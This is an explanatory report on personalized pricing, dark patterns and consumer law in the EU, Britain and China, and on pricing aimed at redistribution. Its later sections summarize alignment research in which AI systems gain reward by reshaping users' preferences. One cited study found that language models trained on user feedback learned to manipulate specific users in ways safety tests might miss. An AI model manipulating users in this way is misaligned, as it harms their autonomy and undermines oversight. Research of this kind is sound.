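The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, passed in 2005, applies to every business that sells to consumers. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of an honest trader and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone changed a decision or suffered significant harm.

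In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but can still have cognitive biases, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. Otherwise, sellers could pass the average-consumer test too easily, since a perfectly careful shopper would see through most tricks. The court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way.

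The shop that invented the $90 price would almost certainly break this law. Another EU rule makes the case even easier to prove. A shop that advertises a price cut must generally show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days, so an authority could compare the $90 with the shop's records without having to ask how the shoppers reasoned.

Sellers are otherwise largely free to choose their prices. Since May 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers if they used automated decision-making to personalize a price. As with New York's notice, the seller doesn't have to explain which data it used or what other people pay. Dynamic prices that are the same for everyone don't need the notice. The directive also excludes most passenger transport and health care, so a personalized taxi fare in Prague probably wouldn't need a notice, and the housebound customer's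 medicine might not either.

Data-protection law may help her more. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the details people enter when they order pharmacy medicines online are health data, so a pharmacy would generally need her explicit consent to use them to set her price.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from designing or running an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban on dark patterns has two large exceptions. It applies only to platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and it excludes anything that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data-protection regulation already covers. A fake countdown on a shop's own website is outside Article 25 because the shop isn't a platform. The same countdown on a marketplace is probably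 outside it too, because the older directive covers misleading sales claims. In both cases, the authority has to use the general test or the directive's list of banned practices.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on November 11 to fill such gaps. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, haven't yet taken positions on it and can change any part. If they pass it, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

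The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 countries. The change would also let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the act's title is misleading, because it would also govern unfair selling in physical shops.

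Article 10 would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article borrows its wording from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface. It also lists designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to that list without a new act of Parliament.

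Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten banned designs, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and concedes that existing law often prohibits these tricks already. But authorities have had to prove unfairness case by case. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. That finding came seventeen years after the directive, which is a good argument for a list that leaves less to dispute.

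A fixed list can also catch harmless designs. The technology lobby group CCIA objects in a press release, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. Lawmakers could fix that by exempting security messages. CCIA also complains that the act duplicates laws that authorities don't yet enforce consistently. That is partly fair, but Article 10 would cover ordinary web shops, which Article 25 never did.

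### Who counts as vulnerable?

The restriction on personalized pricing is narrower. Article 13 would prohibit prices based on profiling (using software to evaluate personal traits from someone's data) "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm", but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable.

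Suppose one pharmacy has a note on file that a customer is disabled and can't leave home, and uses it to charge her $18. It would struggle to deny knowing about her situation. A second pharmacy's software has detected only that people who order from her street late at night rarely stop buying when prices rise. That pharmacy also charges her $18, but nobody there has classified her. Article 13 could ban the first price but not the second.

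The rule that traders needn't look for vulnerability has a sensible purpose. CCIA fears that companies would otherwise have to monitor customers for signs of addiction or financial distress. But the rule also gives sellers a reason to avoid learning which customers are vulnerable. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to test whether they charge higher prices to groups such as disabled people. The test could use a sample of customers who agreed to take part, without labeling anyone else.

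The definition of vulnerability may also leave people out. The draft refers to disability, age, credulity, or any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not only from belonging to a category. Peters reports CCIA's view that the definition is vague and subjective. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that it is too strict, because exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how someone responds to a sales pitch at some times and not others.

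For prices, the definition's reference to judgment seems the biggest problem. A mother with a sick child, no car and one pharmacy within reach may be thinking clearly but have nowhere else to go. Unless a court reads the definition broadly, a seller could exploit her lack of alternatives without breaching Article 13. A disabled customer has a better claim, since the draft lists disability separately.

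What counts as harm is also unclear. The housebound customer is better off paying $18 than going without her medicine, but worse off than if she paid $10 like everyone else. A court that used the first comparison would almost never find that a price had harmed anyone who understood what they were buying. The second comparison makes more sense for a rule about personalized prices, and the final text could specify it.

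### Tickets, advertising and the off switch

The draft has a separate rule for dynamic pricing of cultural and sporting events. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that a company that makes buyers wait in a virtual queue would have to keep them updated on the price and tell them the most it could reach. A fan who joins a queue when tickets cost €90 would know that they might cost €250 by the time she reaches the front, and could decide whether to wait. The rule as reported doesn't limit how high the price can go. A cautious organizer might state a maximum of €1,000 that it never expects to charge, which would give fans very little useful information and might scare some away.

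The EU's Digital Fairness Act is narrower than Kitson (2026) suggests in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. Kitson describes it as restricting personalized advertising and pricing that target minors or exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 restricts only advertising to known minors and advertising that uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability, but Article 12 does not include one. The "reasonable certainty" threshold also narrows the ban on harmful personalized prices.

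Domínguez de Olazábal objects most to Article 17, which covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use. Companies would mainly have to let people turn these off. The Commission considered turning them off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on such features, 58% preferred to opt in.

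People who answer consultations aren't a representative sample, but Maier and colleagues' figures on nudges also suggest that the default matters. An off switch may do little if few people use it. Many people enjoy autoplay, though, and would have to turn it on themselves if it were off by default.

The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. Losses of that size are far too small to count as significant harm to an individual under the AI Act, so consumer law matters more for ordinary shopping.

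### Britain and China

Britain has its own version of the EU's unfair-practices law, and since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies that break it up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court. The CMA doesn't treat dynamic pricing as unlawful in itself, but it objects if a seller misleads customers about it. It investigated Ticketmaster over 2024 ticket sales for the Oasis reunion tour, after fans complained that prices had jumped while they queued. Ticketmaster had sold standing tickets at two fixed prices and released the more expensive ones once the cheaper ones had gone, without warning the people waiting. The CMA found no evidence that an algorithm was changing prices in real time. Ticketmaster had also sold "platinum" seats for almost 2.5 times the standard price without making clear that they often came with no extra benefits. In September 2025, it agreed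 to give fans 24 hours' notice of tiered prices, show more price information in its queues and stop using misleading labels. It paid no fine and can still sell standing tickets at two prices.

China's rules focus more on unequal treatment. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, prohibits companies from using automated decisions to give people unreasonably different prices. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 apply the same idea to prices based on shopping habits, and consumer regulations from 2024 prohibit charging people different prices for the same thing under the same conditions without their knowledge. Chinese shoppers call this practice "using big data to cheat regulars". The word "unreasonably" leaves room for exceptions. Antitrust guidelines from 2021 let dominant platforms justify limited-time offers for new users, and price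 differences that arise at random under fair rules, as Instacart said the differences in its tests did. In the best-known case, which began before the 2021 law took effect, a top-tier member of the travel site Ctrip paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room that the hotel itself sold for about 1,378 yuan. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing awarded her a refund and damages of about 4,777 yuan, largely because Ctrip had promised members like her a discount. She won by showing that the company had misled her, and did not have to prove how an algorithm had chosen her price. Officials have also used campaigns. In late 2024 China's internet regulator told platforms to check their own algorithms for this kind of pricing.

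### What passes every test

Three tests recur in these rules: whether the seller hid something, whether the customer was vulnerable, and whether the practice caused harm. The first test decided the Ticketmaster and Ctrip cases and also underlies the EU's personalized-price notice. On harm, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires only a likely effect on a decision, while Article 13 of the draft requires likely harm and the AI Act requires significant harm. Under China's rules, it also matters whether there was a good reason to treat two customers differently.

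The table gives the likely answers for some familiar cases in the EU. Courts haven't ruled on most of them.

| Practice | AI Act, Article 5 | Other EU law today | Draft Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge fare shown before booking | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Honest text asking a household to use less power | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Personal discount in an online shop | Allowed | Notice probably needed | Allowed for most adults |
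| $18 medicine for a customer stuck at home | Probably allowed | Doubtful without explicit consent to use health data | Banned if the seller knows she is vulnerable and harm is likely |
| Fake crossed-out price | Probably allowed, because each loss is small | Banned | Banned |
| Chatbot that tricks a poor customer into a ruinous loan | Banned | Banned | Banned |

British and Chinese rules also allow the surge fare and the text message, as long as everyone in the same situation gets the same fare and nobody misstates the facts. They allow off-peak electricity rates and loyalty discounts with clear terms too. But a permitted practice doesn't necessarily benefit the customer. For example, the cleaner who always has to travel during the Friday surge pays the higher fare every time.

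Uber's messages to drivers fall outside most of these rules for a different reason. Consumer law protects people who buy things, and a driver is working. A separate EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, prohibits labor platforms from using automated systems to put undue pressure on workers. National authorities and courts would have to decide whether telling a driver they are $10 short of $330 counts as undue pressure.

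None of the rules on manipulation would stop a seller from raising the price for everybody. In the Prague simulation, riders lost far more from the platform's uniform fare than from the switch to personal fares, yet the uniform fare is visible to every rider, singles out nobody and involves no trick.

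## Can a steering system be built to serve the people it steers?

The laws on personalized prices and manipulation forbid certain methods, but a seller that obeys all of them can still set its software to maximize profit. A system meant to serve the people it steers would need a different objective, and somebody would have to decide whose gains count for how much.

### Three objectives and one seat

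Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last seat on a bus. Ana is richer and would pay $40, while Ben would pay $25. A system that maximizes profit sells the seat to Ana for $40. One that maximizes total welfare also gives it to Ana, but the price she pays doesn't matter.

A third objective uses welfare weights. A person's weight is the value the system's designer places on that person getting one more dollar. One common rule sets weights in inverse proportion to income, so if Ben earns half as much as Ana, a dollar to him counts twice as much. A free seat is then worth $40 if Ana gets it and $50 if Ben does, which reverses the ranking.

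| Outcome | Profit | Total welfare | Weighted welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays $40 and the bus company keeps it | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Ben rides free | $0 | $25 | $50 |
| Ana pays $40 and Ben gets the money | $0 | $40 | $80 |

The flip depends on Ben getting the seat cheaply. If he pays more than $10 and the company's dollars have a weight of one, weighted welfare is higher when Ana rides. Selling the seat to Ana and giving Ben the cash is better than either outcome, but the company would need to know that Ben is poor. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, point out that if a program offers better terms to people who say they are needy, everyone has a reason to say so. The case for adjusting prices is strongest when cash can't be directed to the people who need it.

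### A price for each objective

A designer who can't see need can still infer something from willingness to pay, since richer people can usually pay more. Dworczak, in *Inequality and Market Design*, derives the best price in a simple case. Suppose willingness to pay ranges evenly from $0 to $100 and the service costs *c* to provide. If weights average 1 across everyone and don't vary too much, the best single price is

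*p* = *c* + (1 − *Λ*)(100 − *p*)

where *Λ* is the average weight of the people who buy. If buyers are richer than average, *Λ* is below 1 and the price should exceed the cost, with everyone getting an equal share of the markup, including people who don't buy. If buyers are poorer than average, the formula gives a subsidy.

In this example, the cost is $20, and the weight falls steadily from 1.5 for someone who would pay nothing to 0.5 for someone who would pay $100.

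| Objective | Price | Share who buy | Total welfare per person | Weighted welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | $20.00 | 80% | $32.00 | $24.53 |
| Weighted welfare | $30.62 | 69% | $31.44 | $24.97 |
| Profit | $60.00 | 40% | $24.00 | $21.07 |

Moving from the first price to the second lowers total welfare by 56 cents per person and raises weighted welfare by 44 cents. The profit-maximizing price does much worse on both measures, even with the seller's profit counted in full. In this example, ending profit maximization matters far more than getting the weights exactly right.

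### When rationing beats the market price

In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) conclude that a regulator that controls one market and can't see who is poor should base its policy on where the inequality lies.

If sellers are generally poorer than buyers, the regulator should charge buyers more than sellers receive and share the difference among all the sellers. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing an early draft, suggests that a ride-hailing platform could use the gap between fares and driver pay to buy insurance for its drivers.

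That helps well-off drivers as much as poor ones. If some drivers are much poorer than others, it can be better to raise pay above the market level, because people who will drive for very little probably need the money. In Northwestern University's *When inequality is significant, free markets are not necessarily the way* (2020), Kominers points to people who kept driving for ride-hailing companies early in the pandemic despite the risk.

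The drawback is that higher pay attracts more drivers than there are trips. Suppose riders want 100 trips, and the lowest pay drivers would accept is spread evenly upward from zero. At $10 a trip, 100 drivers want to work, and they gain an average of $5 each over the least they would accept, or $500 in total. At $11, 110 drivers want the 100 trips. If the app chooses among them at random, those who work gain an average of $5.50 each, or $550 in total. Riders pay $100 more, but drivers gain only $50 more, because some trips go to drivers who barely want them while others who want them more get none.

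Half the money is lost, so the higher price is worthwhile only if a dollar matters more than twice as much to the drivers who gain as to the people who pay. The supplement to *Redistribution Through Markets* shows that this factor of two holds for small price changes under much more general assumptions. The example keeps the number of trips at 100, but Kominers warns that higher fares reduce demand, which leaves drivers with fewer hours.

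Rationing buyers is harder to justify, because the poorest people often don't buy at all. The 2018 draft of *Redistribution through Markets* concluded that rationing was never optimal if the regulator could also hand out cash. The published version allows that it can help if even the poorest buyers value the good well above its cost and there is almost enough for everyone, but the regulator should always sell a guaranteed version at a higher price as well. A bus company might sell certain seats for $30 and $5 tickets in a lottery for the rest, so that people like Ana buy a guaranteed seat and leave the lottery to others.

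Akbarpour and colleagues find that market prices are still best in many and perhaps most settings, including for most affordable everyday goods. Giving goods away or selling them cheaply works better for essentials such as housing and basic health care, where low willingness to pay is more likely to reflect poverty than a lack of interest.

Price controls can fail to help the people they are meant to help. National Affairs' *Free for All* reproduces the abstract of a rent control study, which found that tenants with higher incomes gained the most. Rent control transferred almost no wealth in cases where the owner was rich and the tenant was poor.

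*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that governments should leave prices alone and redistribute through income tax under strict conditions, which include tastes being unrelated to earning ability. Health care doesn't meet these conditions, because two people with the same low income may have very different needs. A tax office can't tell them apart by income, but their purchases reveal some of the difference. Subsidizing small amounts of care and taxing large amounts can therefore help in ways that an income tax can't.

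*Market design response to the energy crisis* (2023) proposes a similar scheme for electricity, in which a household pays a capped price up to a threshold and a higher price beyond it. The threshold is based on the household's observable characteristics, so a household with a need that isn't observable, such as running medical equipment all night, could pay the higher price for electricity it can't do without.

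### Charging richer buyers more

Personalized pricing could redistribute if it charged richer people more. In *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2024) study how to divide a monopolist's customers into groups when gains to those with low willingness to pay count for more.

In the earlier example, six people would pay $1 for a song, six would pay $2 and six would pay $3. The grouping that gave buyers the largest total surplus, $12, gave $10 of it to the $3 buyers. A redistributive designer could instead put all the $1 and $2 buyers in one group and the $3 buyers in another. The seller earns the same from the first group at $1 as at $2, so it can charge $1, and it charges the second group $3.

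| Grouping | Surplus of $2 buyers | Surplus of $3 buyers | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | $0 | $6 | $24 |
| Largest total surplus for buyers | $2 | $10 | $24 |
| Redistributive | $6 | $0 | $30 |

Buyers as a group get half as much as under the second grouping, and the seller gets $6 more. Leaving the seller's profit aside, this is an improvement only if a dollar to a $2 buyer counts at least two and a half times as much as a dollar to a $3 buyer. (The $1 buyers gain nothing in any row.)

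The approach also uses willingness to pay as a sign of wealth, so it would put the housebound pharmacy customer in the higher-priced group with the rich.

### When the system changes what people want

Purchases show what people want only if they understand the choice and nobody is pressuring them. Even then, a system that learns from behavior can raise its score by changing what people want. A clothing app might lead a customer who was happy with two jackets to want a new one every month. Her purchases and satisfaction ratings would both rise, and it would be hard to say whether the app had served her.

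*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. The usual model of a learning system has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one reward function that scores the results. The paper adds the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action can score well by one and badly by another.

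In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new values. A system that maximizes the total, scoring each exposure by Bob's values at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would want this only after he had been converted.

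Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the outcome.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves a satisfied person |
| The person at the start | Locks in old wants, including harmful ones |
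| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version, none of which may prefer having no system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

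They find that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. A system that plans less far ahead can't manipulate people slowly, but it also overlooks long-term harms, such as readers losing trust in clickbait. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles which of a friend's changing preferences to follow.

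Later experiments suggest that the risk extends beyond toy examples. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models could learn to manipulate particular users, and standard safety tests might miss this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that an assistant will miss changes in a person or in society if it treats the person's current preferences as fixed.

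As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's preferences under the system with those under a baseline, then limiting both the total difference and the change in any one step. A shop could estimate the baseline by withholding recommendations from a random group of customers, but that would show only average shifts. Limiting the size of a change also restricts a program that helps people quit smoking as much as one that gets them to gamble.

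### Limits that need no perfect measure

Some protections don't require anyone to measure what people really want. They all give something up.

The simplest approach is to ban sellers from using certain data to set prices, as some of the new American laws do. Like those laws, a broad ban can remove discounts as well as markups. A narrow ban on data that mainly reveal distress, such as medical or court records, would prevent some of the cruelest markups and probably cost shoppers little, since few people get discounts because they are in distress.

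Another option is to cap the gap between the highest and lowest price. Suppose the film site in the earlier example can still charge its two groups different prices, but the higher can be at most 50% above the lower.

| Rule | First group's price | Second group's price | First group's surplus per customer | Second group's surplus per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
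| 50% cap | $8.82 | $5.88 | $3.12 | $0.85 |
| One price | $6.67 | $6.67 | $4.44 | $0.56 |

The site meets the cap partly by raising the lower price. The first group gains 62 cents per customer and the second loses 40. If customers in the second group are poorer, and a dollar matters more than about 1.55 times as much to them as to the first group, the cap does harm. If the first group pays more because it has no alternative, as is more likely with medicine than with films, the cap protects the people who most need it.

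Letting people opt in to personal pricing can hurt those who stay out. The shop described earlier has one customer like A, who would usually still buy at $12, and two like B, who often wouldn't. With one price for everyone, it charges $10. Suppose it now offers personal prices to customers who share their data, and the B's join because they get a price of $9.90. A has no reason to join, because the shop would learn from her data that she would pay more. The shop can then charge everyone outside the program $12, so A pays $2 more without having agreed to anything. Requiring consent protects people's privacy, but those who decline can still be charged more unless something else holds down their price.

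Regulators could also make companies publish audits of outcomes. Augias and colleagues show that a regulator could in principle enforce any of their redistributive groupings by checking only how many customers paid each price, because the seller couldn't earn more by regrouping its customers while keeping those numbers the same. But the regulator would need to know which distribution of prices to aim for, which is a demanding requirement.

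A more practical audit would keep a random group of customers on a uniform price and compare how the others fared, including disabled customers and those with only one shop nearby. Central Hudson's survey suggests also asking customers what they would pay to keep the system or be rid of it. Audits can expose harm that no individual shopper would see, but they don't stop it by themselves. They also cost money and may require sensitive data, and a company can learn to do well on whatever the audit measures.

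### Software that shops for the buyer

Buyers can also use their own software. A shopping agent can check dozens of sellers, ignore a countdown clock and wait days for a better price. If it is designed to serve the buyer, its goals are closer to hers than those of the shop's software.

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

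Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of the four markets, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The extra $2.45 paid by a buyer with the weaker agent was roughly 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

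People barely noticed the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, bargaining with colleagues, so the gap between the models could be larger or smaller in a real market. Newer models have since overtaken both, but better models don't necessarily reduce a buyer's disadvantage, which depends on the gap between the buyer's agent and the seller's.

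*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated retail bargaining, found that some buyers' agents broke their budgets, paid more than the retail price or got stuck in endless negotiations. Agents also settled more readily when they had larger budgets, so someone who tells her agent the most she can afford may pay more, as if the seller had known her willingness to pay. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than when the two sides were evenly matched.

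Specialized software may bargain better than general assistants. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), custom-built statistical agents gained more from trading games than 216 people or several leading language models did. They did so by making aggressive offers, even though others often rejected them. A large retailer can afford to build such an agent more easily than a shopper can.

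A buyer's agent can keep a buyer from overpaying out of haste or ignorance, and it may weaken the sales techniques of AI sellers. But the buyer gives another company a detailed record of what she wants and can afford, and that company may take commissions from shops. If richer people buy better agents, bargaining will also move money from poor to rich, which is the opposite of what welfare weights would justify. A free, capable agent with a legal duty to its user would reduce that problem. It still couldn't do much for the woman with only one pharmacy, because she can't buy elsewhere, which is the strongest move in any negotiation.
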